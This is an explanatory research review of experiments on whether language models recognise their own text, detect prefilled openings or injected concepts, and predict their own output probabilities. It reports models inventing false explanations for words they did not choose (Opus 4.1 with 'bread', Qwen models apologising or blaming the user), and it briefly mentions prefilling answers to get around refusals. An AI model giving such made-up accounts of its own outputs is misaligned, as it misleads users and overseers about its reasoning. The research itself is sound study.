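The drop was largest when Llama was its default Assistant and smaller when the prompt assigned it another character. So the effect, like Llama's claims of authorship, can't depend only on which network wrote the text.

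In a related test, G. asked Llama what it thinks about when it looks at the stars and had it answer as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. Llama then read each answer twice, once with the original role in the prompt and once with "a helpful assistant" instead. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high with the assistant prompt, but the gap had narrowed by token 80. The model apparently adjusts to a character's way of talking after a few sentences, as it would to any consistent style.

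The exact ratios in this test are doubtful. Both averages include a first token with a surprise of 15 to 22 nats, but a model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a surprise of only 11.8 nats. The high values may come from the way the text was formatted for the second reading.

### Larger models and later training stages

Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no effect. Near 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text.

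This could mean that larger models are better at recognizing themselves, but post-training may also make larger models more certain in general. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that post-training reduced entropy more in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones, although the pattern didn't hold reliably in other model families.

To find out when the effect appears during training, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested published checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, an open model, from several training stages. The base model was no more certain on its own text than on other text. The difference appeared with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. This matches Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that a post-trained Llama could pick out its own writing but the base model couldn't.

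Supervised fine-tuning also makes models more certain in general. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy and is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. When the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 wrote stories, supervised fine-tuning lowered its branching factor by 42 percent. The next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, lowered it by 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 15 percent and the preference stage by 26 percent.

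These figures measure how certain the models were while writing, but they don't compare a model's own text with text from other sources. In OLMo-3, a general rise in certainty begins at the same stage as the effect, so one could be causing the other.

### How one token changes the next prediction

To explain the effect, Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 web texts at each of several temperatures and recorded the entropy at every position. As the text grew longer, the entropy stayed roughly flat at T = 1, fell at low temperatures, and rose at high temperatures.

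The network never receives the temperature, so the drift must come from the tokens. A base model has learned from documents of every kind, and a passage of only obvious words, like one sampled at a low temperature, probably comes from a predictable one, such as a license agreement. It makes sense for the model to expect the next words to be obvious too. The unlikely words in text sampled at a high temperature suggest a less predictable document.

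Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested the effect of a single token. They took a fixed text, recorded the entropy H of the next-token prediction, added one token and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with 20 different tokens for the same text, from the model's first choice to much less likely ones. They tested the post-trained model on 20 chat prompts and 50 web texts, and the base model on 50 web texts. In all three cases, the results roughly followed a straight line:

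(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy, and S is the surprise of the added token. The fraction (S − H) / H measures how far the token's surprise was above or below the expected value, relative to that value. The strength of the reaction is a, and β is the change when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

In the soup example, the entropy before the next word, which is also the expected surprise, is 0.80 nats. "Hot" has a surprise of 0.36 nats, 55 percent below the expected value, while "salty" is about 100 percent above it and "thin" 187 percent above. If β is zero, the entropy should fall after "hot" and rise after the other two. With an invented value of 0.1 for a, it would fall by about 6 percent after "hot" and rise by 10 percent after "salty" and 19 percent after "thin".

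At T = 1 these changes average out to zero, because the average surprise equals the entropy. At T = 0.5 the average surprise is only 0.49, so the entropy would fall by about 4 percent per token, to less than half its original value after 20 equally open choices. At T = 2 the average surprise is 1.09, and the entropy would roughly double over the same 20 choices. A different value of a would change the speed, but any positive value gives the pattern Asvin G. and Lindsey found in the base model.

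The estimates of a were similar in all three cases, but β was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative in chat. So in chat, the entropy falls even after a word exactly as surprising as expected. If β were −0.1 in the soup example, "salty" would leave the entropy unchanged, and an average draw at T = 1 would lower it by 10 percent.

The value of β in chat probably doesn't apply to a whole answer, because a fall of 10 percent per token would leave less than 1 percent of the original entropy after 50 tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey say the chat measurements come from the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The first word of an answer can determine a lot, such as whether it starts with a definition or a list, while a word in the middle of a web page usually determines less.

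Some of the difference in β may therefore come from the position and not from the chat format. The start of an answer is also where Yang and colleagues found the largest differences between base and post-trained models, with branching factors as far apart as 12 and 1.2.

### Whether entropy stays flat at T = 1

Other researchers have found that entropy doesn't stay flat at T = 1. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) points out that a perfectly calibrated model would keep the same average entropy however long it wrote. But it found that the entropy of GPT-2 and of an older type of network rose as they generated text.

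Cao and colleagues confirmed this for much larger base models, including Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each. The entropy rose as the output grew longer, and on the articles and stories it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws a token it has hardly seen in training, which disrupts the text that follows.

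The two findings may be compatible, because a slow rise in entropy is hard to see in 20 continuations and would need only a tiny positive β. If entropy grew by 0.05 percent per token, the one-token experiment would be unlikely to detect it, but over 1,000 tokens entropy would grow by about 65 percent.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend: entropy usually fell as the output grew longer, in both base and post-trained models. They also sampled at T = 1, but with top-p at 0.9. In the soup example, this cutoff removes "thin" and lowers the average surprise from 0.80 to 0.64 nats, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall. *Mirostat* (2020) had already described this dependence on the settings. The text became more and more predictable with a small k or p and less and less predictable with a large one, while some values in between kept its predictability steady.

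Yang and colleagues think that models narrow their predictions because they condition on their own output. To test this, they replaced the beginning of the output with random tokens. The entropy of the predictions jumped, then fell again as the model continued. This happened in both base and post-trained models. But the random tokens were meaningless as well as not the model's own, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own text has a special effect. A few paragraphs from a newspaper might narrow the predictions just as much.

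### Steering Llama's representation of surprise

The formula describes how entropy changes with surprise, but it doesn't show that the network computes surprise and uses it. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore looked for surprise in the hidden states. They grouped the states by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve, in order from least to most surprising.

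They then pushed Llama's hidden states toward one of these averages in the first 40 of its 80 layers (0 to 39), without changing the text. Pushing toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing toward low surprise lowered it. The change in entropy was roughly as large as the target surprise value. This is good evidence that Llama's representation of surprise affects how certain its next prediction is.

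Llama's hidden states also represent the entropy of its next prediction, but changing this representation had almost no effect on the actual entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed the hidden states toward entropy values between 0 and 0.93 nats. Across this range, the actual entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. If the representation had controlled the entropy, the change would have been close to 0.93 nats.

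The two steering tests weren't perfectly matched. The push toward entropy values was three times as strong but covered only layers 4 to 20. Still, the results differed greatly, which shows that finding a quantity in a network's hidden states doesn't mean the network uses it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also looked for surprise minus entropy, which a reader needs to tell a high temperature from a low one. Its averages also formed an ordered curve. However, surprise minus entropy tends to rise with surprise, so the curve could appear even if the network represented only surprise. The steering tests also don't show that a model could use this information to state its temperature correctly.

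Entropy has some connection with Llama's claims about authorship. G. analyzed the entropy direction that had made Llama claim or deny writing summaries and found that it mostly reflects a running average of entropy over the preceding text. The running-average part alone produced about 90 percent of the steering effect. But when he compared individual texts without steering, none of the entropy or surprise measures he tried correlated with Llama's claims above about 0.6.

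### Recognition or easier prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the lower entropy as implicit recognition, meaning that the model's predictions show whether it is reading its own output, even if the text it generates never states this. A simpler interpretation is that the next token is easier to predict after likely text, and a model assigns high probability to its own text.

The simpler interpretation explains most of the results. At T = 1, the surprise of Llama's own text equals, on average, the entropy of Llama's predictions. Another model's text will sometimes contain words to which Llama gave a very low probability. If the entropy is 0.02 nats and the next token is the rival, with a probability of 0.003, the surprise is 5.8 nats, almost 300 times the entropy. The formula may not be accurate for such extreme values, but the entropy should rise sharply. Llama would then be less certain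 on other models' text even if it represented nothing about who wrote it.

This would also explain why the effect is larger in bigger post-trained models, if they are more certain to begin with, and why it depends on the role in the prompt. The base model's predictions are more spread out, so another author's words are less unexpected. Llama's entropy was also low on memorized passages, so low entropy isn't specific to a model's own writing.

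In chat, β is strongly negative, which is one argument that something more than predictability is involved. Surprise alone can't explain the negative β, and Asvin G. and Lindsey claim only that surprise accounts for part of the effect. But the negative β is weak evidence that Llama recognizes its own text, because the researchers added the token themselves. It shows that Llama becomes more certain after a plausible first word in a chat answer, regardless of who chose the word.

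Another possible argument comes from the geometry of the hidden states. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared the post-trained model's average hidden states for eight measures of entropy and surprise with the base model's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight measures on web text, but negative for all eight on the model's own chat answers, between −0.06 and −0.38. Llama therefore represents these quantities differently while answering as an assistant. But chat answers differ from web text in format and subject as well as authorship, so this comparison has the same weakness as the first entropy comparison.

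A better test would compare texts that are equally surprising to Llama. Researchers would put passages by Llama and by another model in the assistant's turn, matched so that Llama's surprise and entropy followed nearly the same course up to a certain point, and then compare the entropy of its next prediction. If the entropy was still lower on Llama's own passages, predictability couldn't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also use answers that Llama wrote at a high temperature, which would contain many unlikely words. If the entropy on these answers was as high as on equally surprising text by others, that would favor the simpler interpretation.

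Under either interpretation, an engineer with the weights could get the same information as the model, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did when they calculated its surprise and entropy.

### Models trained on other authors' answers

The effect appears earlier in training than one would expect if models had to learn to recognize their own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey had suggested that post-training rewards a model for recognizing that it is continuing its own work. This would fit reinforcement learning best, because there the model is rewarded for good answers it wrote itself. But supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce the effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey classify that method as off-policy because the example answers don't come from the model being trained, and they classify direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of existing answers, the same way. They find it surprising that both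 methods produce the effect and can't fully explain it.

They propose that the effect could build on itself. Post-training makes the model more certain about text in the assistant's turn, so its answers there contain more low-surprise tokens. The mechanism already in the base model then lowers the entropy further. This explanation doesn't require the model to learn anything about authorship, so it fits the simpler interpretation better than the idea of a reward for self-recognition.

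An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a model may not need much training to grow more certain when it reads its own text. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever its top choice had a low probability, a smaller post-trained Llama supplied the next word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's entropy dropped after them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already write predictable, assistant-like text and that post-training mainly steers it toward such text. But they didn't test whether the base model was more certain on its own answers than on answers written by people.

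Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how a model distinguishes its own text from other text, or how its representation of surprise changes the entropy. They add that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers could still produce a different kind of recognition. The questions were simple, and some of the experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. The comparisons between models also used systems well behind the best available.

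They didn't test models working as agents, whose own text alternates with web pages, files and the output of other programs. In a small experiment of this kind, Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a message about what had happened. The models were less certain about their next step when the message reported that something had spoiled the plan, or was random noise, than when it reported that everything was going as expected. The effect was smaller in models with heavier post-training. All of the messages came from outside the model, so the difference in certainty must have come from how unexpected they were, not from who wrote them.

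## Models asked whether the opening of an answer was theirs

Asking a model whether it wrote a prefilled opening is a better test than pasting a finished text into a new conversation, because the KV cache still holds what the model computed while reading the prompt. Those computations may include a plan, in the loose sense of anything that makes some openings more likely than others, and the model could compare the opening with that plan.

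Researchers can also alter the model's stored states while leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. If the model then changes its answer about whether it wrote the opening, that answer must depend on those states. A test that changes only the text can't show this.

### Claude and the word "bread"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran such a test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. In each trial, the user showed the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought about. Lindsey wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident, and the model typically called it an accident.

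This answer alone doesn't show that Claude consulted a plan, since anyone can see that "bread" has little to do with a painting. Lindsey therefore changed Claude's hidden states and left the text as it was. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the hidden state at the point where Claude was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added this vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

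Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4.1 disowned the prefilled word less often when he added the matching vector slightly past the middle of the network, and the drop was larger than with a vector for a different word. Adding the matching vector only at the user's follow-up question had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the prefilled word.

The drop was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. Lindsey reports each model's drop at its best layer and strength, which makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. With 50 trials, chance alone moves a rate near 50 percent by about 7 percentage points, so some of the smaller drops may be noise.

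The paper's success rate of about 20 percent comes from a different test, in which Lindsey told the models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. The figure is how often Opus 4 and 4.1, at the best settings, noticed the injection and named the right concept. The commercial models almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

Lindsey scored the prefill test generously in one respect. In the "bread" example, Opus 4.1 later recognized that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it, but Lindsey didn't count such answers as disowning the word. The question also offered only two options, intention and accident. A model that answers "accident" denies meaning the word but doesn't claim that someone else put it there.

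### A changed plan or a changed sentence

The experiment shows that Claude's verdict depends on hidden states from before the prefilled word. It is less clear what those states represent. In Lindsey's interpretation, the vector makes Claude find a plan to say "bread" where there was none. He took the vector from a point where Claude was about to talk about bread, so it could well represent such a plan.

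But the vector might instead change how Claude understands the sentence. If Claude represented the sentence as related to bread, "bread" would be a reasonable answer, and Claude could accept it without remembering any plan. Lindsey measured whether the models could still copy out the sentence, to make sure he hadn't overwritten it. This is a useful check, but a model could copy the sentence correctly and still associate it with bread. Lindsey describes a range of ways a model might judge the answer, from working out again what it would have said to looking up a stored prediction.

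He suggests that attention could make the comparison, with the prefilled word as the query and the earlier prediction as the key. This would be useful in ordinary prediction, because tracking how surprising the text has been helps a model predict what comes next. It could also help a post-trained model resist users who prefill an answer to get around a refusal.

Critics have focused on the test in which models report injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, and four open models often mistook these for injections. The models may therefore have noticed something unusual without knowing that anyone had changed their hidden states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but couldn't reliably identify the concept.

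The prefill result is harder to explain this way. Claude became less likely to disown the prefilled word after an injection, whereas a model that only detected something unusual should have become more likely to disown it. The effect was stronger when the injected concept matched the word, so the content of the injection mattered.

Lindsey used only one wording of the prefill question, and small changes in a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. *Latent Introspection* reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had injected concepts into its earlier context, although its later layers contained signs that it had detected them. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how a model might introspect, its sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percent. A model's denial may therefore depend more on the prompt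 than on what the model could detect.

### Llama's preferred topics

Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied longer openings in the paper where they measured Llama's entropy on its own text. They wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The other seven pairs covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

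Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open prompt at T = 1, from both the post-trained model and its base model. In all eight domains, the post-trained model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model repeated its own, and it named fewer different topics overall. They conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before it writes its first token.

This commitment is only as strong as the agreement between the answers. Llama gets the same prompt in all 50 runs, so its hidden states before the first token are identical, up to rounding. If 40 answers were about pizza and 10 about sushi, the same states would have come before both. They could contain a strong preference for pizza, but they couldn't determine which runs would be about pizza and which about sushi. That depends on sampling, which happens after Llama has computed the plan.

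Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested what happens when an opening departs from the plan. They took the first few tokens of Llama's own greedy answers to the specific prompts, such as "Haggis is", and used them as prefills. Llama would have started this way anyway after "Describe haggis", but probably not after "Think of a food". They sampled ten answers for each combination and measured the average entropy from the 6th to the 300th token.

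In the post-trained model, entropy was higher after the open prompt in every domain, as one would expect if the prefill conflicted with a plan, but in the base model it was lower. One sentence in the paper reverses these directions, but the abstract and the chart caption support the ones given here.

Llama's entropy rises after surprising words, which could also explain the result for the post-trained model. "Haggis" is almost certain to appear in an answer to "Describe haggis" and much less likely after a request for any food, so the higher entropy after the open request doesn't show that Llama looks back at a plan. For the base model, entropy was lower after the open prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows down an answer that could have been about anything, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the prefill was present after both prompts.

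### Swapping the record of the question

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama to say explicitly whether the opening of its response was a prefill. They told it there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the opening. Llama had to answer the question in the prompt first, then look for signs such as an abrupt change of style, and then decide.

The researchers then replaced the keys and values stored in the KV cache for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". They could do this because the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens. The text of the conversation stayed the same. The table gives the results for this pair.

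| Opening of the answer | Stored record of the prompt | Llama's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own choice of food | "Think of a food" | Not a prefill |
| Llama's own choice of food | "Describe haggis" | Prefill |
| "Haggis is", typed by the researchers | "Think of a food" | Prefill |
| "Haggis is", typed by the researchers | "Describe haggis" | Not a prefill |

The swap could make Llama falsely report a prefill in all eight domains. Swapping the record from the first token of the answer onward worked in only five, and the other three needed a different starting point.

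For the reverse test, the researchers used the five domains in which Llama reliably detected short prefills of 4 to 15 tokens: food, sports, chemical elements, art forms and technologies. Before the swap, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. Because the researchers chose cases where detection worked, these figures don't show how often Llama detects prefills in general.

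The two results are stronger evidence together than either is alone. If swapping the record only disrupted Llama's judgment, Llama might reject every opening, but it wouldn't also accept one it had correctly rejected before the swap.

### A comparison made at the last moment

Llama might register a mismatch while it reads the opening and report it later, or it might make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The difference matters because Llama does register surprise as it reads, and this surprise affects how certain its next predictions are.

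To tell these explanations apart, Asvin G. and Lindsey swapped the record of the prompt after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began analyzing that answer. The swap didn't alter the cached hidden states for the answer, including any trace of surprise in them, but Llama's verdict still changed. If the verdict had been a stored report of earlier surprise, it would have stayed the same, so Llama must have used the record of the prompt while preparing its verdict.

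To test whether the new comparison used the same internal directions that represent surprise, the researchers calculated how the swap changed the output of attention at each layer and split this change into two parts. Adding only the part along the directions they had found for entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder had the full effect of the swap. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the directions they had identified, though Llama might also represent surprise in others.

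Asvin G. and Lindsey think this may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity poorly predicted which texts Llama claimed as its own. If explicit claims and changes in certainty depend on different mechanisms, a text could make Llama more certain without making it more likely to claim the text.

A simpler explanation for some of these results involves no plan. The swap replaces everything Llama has stored about the prompt, including the question. If the cache indicates that the user asked about haggis, an answer about pizza doesn't fit, and Llama could reasonably attribute its opening to someone else. An outside reader given the wrong question would do the same. Asking Llama to repeat the question after the swap would help to test this. If it still repeated "Think of a food" but now denied starting the answer about pizza, a stored preference for a topic would be a better explanation.

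It is harder to explain the correct detections as a misreading of the question, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". But "Haggis is" may be an odd way to begin that answer. In a published example without a prefill, Llama answered a similar request with "The concept I've chosen to explain is". An opening without such an introduction could look foreign to Llama even if it had no preference among foods.

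In another example, Llama correctly reported a prefill in an answer about the color blue, and explained that one phrase was more elaborate than its usual language. The instructions had told it to look for this kind of sign. But the swap experiments suggest that the verdict depends on the stored record of the prompt, so Llama's explanation may have little to do with how it reached the verdict.

### How often Claude Opus 4.5 notices

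Asvin G. and Lindsey tested one model from 2024 on a few short prompts. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on many more questions but did not examine the models' internals. The questions were about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings.

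They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer. Afterward, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted all of its own texts but flagged only 9 to 35 percent of the inserted ones, depending on where the text was. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was therefore 55 to 68 percent, while guessing scores 50 percent. Opus 4.5 was always right when it denied writing a text in this test, but its claim to have written one was weak evidence that it had.

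The choice of questions may have helped avoid false alarms. Opus 4.5 answered all of them consistently, so its own answers would rarely have differed from what it was likely to say. On questions with more varied answers, sampling would be more likely to produce text that looked foreign to the model.

The wording of the test also affected the results. With the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 flagged 95 percent of the insertions into its reasoning. Warning models about possible prefills before they continued also raised detection but produced more false alarms.

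### Noticing a prefill and going along with it

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether a model resisted the inserted text, meaning its final answer moved back toward its usual preference. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08 across models and conditions). When the researchers wrote the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the insertion but went along with it in 28 percent of trials, and resisted without flagging it in 12 percent. With a complete earlier answer, the figures were 4 and 28 percent.

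Flagging the inserted reasoning and resisting it also depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but hardly resisted it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference, which affected flagging less.

Style was apparently a better clue to an insertion than an argument for the wrong option. This is some evidence against explaining all detection by a comparison with a planned answer. If models relied mainly on that comparison, arguing for the wrong option should have given the insertion away. An outside reader who knew Claude's writing could use style too, as in the authorship tests. A model might also return to its usual preference just because it still has that preference, without recognizing that someone else wrote the earlier text.

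In longer transcripts, models sometimes relied on clues even less related to their own earlier computation. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts to fix real software problems. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones.

The test software had also left hidden formatting tags in messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models said the text wasn't theirs. Opus 4.5 did well on the software transcripts but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. A model's score on one kind of transcript is therefore a poor predictor of how well it recognizes its own text in others.

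### Reactions when nobody asks

Models rarely mention a prefill unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on ordinary conversations in which one of the assistant's turns had been replaced. When asked directly, Opus 4.6 separated original turns from replacements with an AUC of 0.80. When the user only asked for a continuation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

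In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) made the tampering much more obvious. While a model answered a simple factual question, his program replaced every "the" in its output with one unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe". He tested 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, each on 100 questions and 101 replacements. A panel of three language models classified the answers.

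In all 19 models, the average surprise over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer. Between 62 and 97 percent of the answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 percent of the answers remarked on the word, but fewer than 0.1 percent of all the answers stated that a word had been substituted.

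Many of the remarks contained false explanations. After "scarf" appeared in its answer, Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Another Qwen model blamed the user for the word "doormat". These models gave plausible explanations for words they hadn't chosen, as Opus 4.1 did with "bread", but here nobody had altered the models' hidden states.

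The rise in surprise doesn't show that the models recognized interference with their own output, because a stray "canoe" would make the next words harder to predict in anyone's text. Cetoli also compared the tokens after each replacement with the average of a whole clean answer, rather than with the same point in that answer. The models had little chance to explain what had happened, because the program kept changing their explanations. One Qwen model wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern". A typo is also a sensible first guess for a model with no reason to expect tampering, since training data contain far more typos than secretly edited answers.

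### Unlikely draws and likely prefills

A model that compares an opening with a plan can tell whether the two match, but not whether the opening was sampled or typed by a person. Suppose a model accepts "hot" and "salty" as its own after "The soup was too" but rejects "thin". It will be wrong whenever a person types "hot" and whenever the sampler draws "thin", and the sampler draws "thin" more often at higher temperatures. A more careful comparison couldn't prevent these mistakes, because a typed word looks the same to the model as a sampled one.

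A higher temperature should therefore make a model more often deny writing text that it did write. The rate of these false denials over many conversations would be evidence of the temperature. But a model usually has only one opening to judge in a single conversation, and a mismatch could come from a high temperature, a prefill or an unlikely draw at an ordinary temperature.

A plan gives the model information that a reader of the transcript lacks. The reader can't tell from an answer about haggis that Llama would usually have chosen, say, pizza. But anyone who has the weights or can ask Llama the same question many times could find this out.

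Researchers could test this account directly by having Llama answer "Think of a food" at several temperatures without prefills, then asking whether someone else had written the opening. In other trials, they could prefill the opening that Llama produces most often. If Llama relies on a plan, its false alarms should increase with temperature, and it should accept the prefilled opening as its own.

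## Models asked to predict or produce their own output probabilities

If Llama picks pizza in 40 conversations out of 50 and sushi in the other 10, each answer is one of several it could have given. A model that understood this could state roughly how likely each answer was. It might also change the odds on request, such as by picking a food fairly from a list. These are separate abilities, since a model could give two words equal probability without being able to report it, or describe a fair choice without making one.

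Temperature complicates both tasks. In the soup example, the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.70, but at T = 0.5 the routine draws it 91 percent of the time. A model with perfect access to its own probabilities but no information about the temperature would wrongly predict 70 percent. If a user asks for "red" 70 percent of the time and "blue" 30 percent, a model that assigns exactly those probabilities will write "red" 84 percent of the time at T = 0.5. It would need to assign "red" about 60 percent to produce it 70 percent of the time, but that assignment would be wrong at T = 1. A fair coin is easier because two equal logits stay equal at any temperature.

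### Coins, dice and Shakespeare plays

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts that call for a random choice, such as flipping a coin or picking a Shakespeare play. Each prompt included an instruction to respond only with the result. A second version of each prompt added a word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The researchers ran each version five times per model and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

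Neither model gave an impossible answer, such as 7 for a die roll. But both answered "heads" in all ten coin flips and "4" in all ten die rolls. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it wrote, first for the plain prompt and then for the prompt that asked for a fair or random choice.

| Choice | Fair probability | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, random | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, random |
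|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Playing card | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Month and day | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Asking for randomness made both models' choice of play much less predictable, but it made DeepSeek almost certain to pick the seven of hearts. Toney-Wails and Wails describe GPT-4.1's result for month and day as nearly perfect because the probability is only about 0.02 too high, but it is also ten times what it should be.

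The DeepSeek figures should be read with some caution. With the plain prompt, the model gave "4" an average probability of 0.30 yet wrote it all five times, which would happen in about one in 400 sets of five if the routine had drawn from those probabilities. The paper also identifies the model both as DeepSeek-Chat and as a version of R1, which reasons before it answers. If the model did reason first, it may have settled on a number before the last step, which is the only step the recorded probability describes. GPT-4.1's answers to the coin and the die are lopsided enough that neither problem would matter.

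### Why a model can state the odds but not produce them

Toney-Wails and Wails also discussed the odds with both models in ordinary chats. In the examples they published, the models described the right distributions. The researchers didn't score these conversations, so the examples show only that a model can describe a distribution correctly and also make lopsided choices.

A model can state that a coin is fair without giving heads and tails equal logits when asked to flip one, because a fact it can state need not affect how it computes another answer. The question "What is the chance of heads?" has one right answer, which appears in many documents, so a model does well by putting nearly all its probability on that answer. When the prompt is "Flip a coin", either heads or tails is correct, and a fair response requires equal logits for both.

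Training gives a model little reason to answer "heads" half the time when asked to flip a coin. A base model learns how often people write "heads" after such a request, which may not be half the time. In post-training, a person or program that judges one answer at a time has no reason to mark down "heads" and can't detect that the model always gives it. This may also be why one version of GPT-3 nearly always picked 63 when asked for a random number. The model can't correct the imbalance across conversations, because each one starts from the same prompt, and therefore the same logits, with no record of earlier flips.

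Raising the temperature wouldn't help much. A probability of 0.999 for "heads" means odds of 999 to 1. At T = 2 the odds are still about 32 to 1, so the routine would draw "heads" 97 percent of the time.

A model that knew its tokens were sampled could get around this by using the sampler as a source of randomness. For example, it could write five arbitrary digits, then answer "heads" if their sum is odd. If each digit had a 60 percent chance of being odd, independently of the others, the sum would be odd 50.02 percent of the time. The instruction to give only the result ruled this out. A model that can run code can more easily call a random number generator.

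With a coin flip, the model also has to work out the odds. Lovering and colleagues, in earlier work that Toney-Wails and Wails build on, put the numbers in the prompt instead. If someone draws blindly from 17 red and 99 blue marbles, "red" should have a probability of about 15 percent. The models' probabilities still didn't match the odds and depended on the wording. The Situational Awareness Dataset by Laine and colleagues includes tasks that directly ask the model to produce a given output distribution, so a misunderstanding about marbles can't explain a failure. But unless the researchers fix the temperature or tell the model what it is, these tasks have the same problem as the request for 70 percent "red".

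### Predicting the second letter of an answer

To state its own output probabilities, a model seems to need some knowledge of what it would write. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tried to teach models this by fine-tuning them on examples. In a typical question, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and just respond.

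The researchers had the model predict without reasoning first, then checked each prediction against what it wrote at temperature 0 in a separate conversation. Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent on sets of prompts it hadn't trained on.

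Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own behavior more accurately than the other model did after training on the same facts. Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on equally many examples of Llama's behavior, reached 31.8 percent. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behavior didn't close the gap, because its accuracy leveled off at about 35 percent. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

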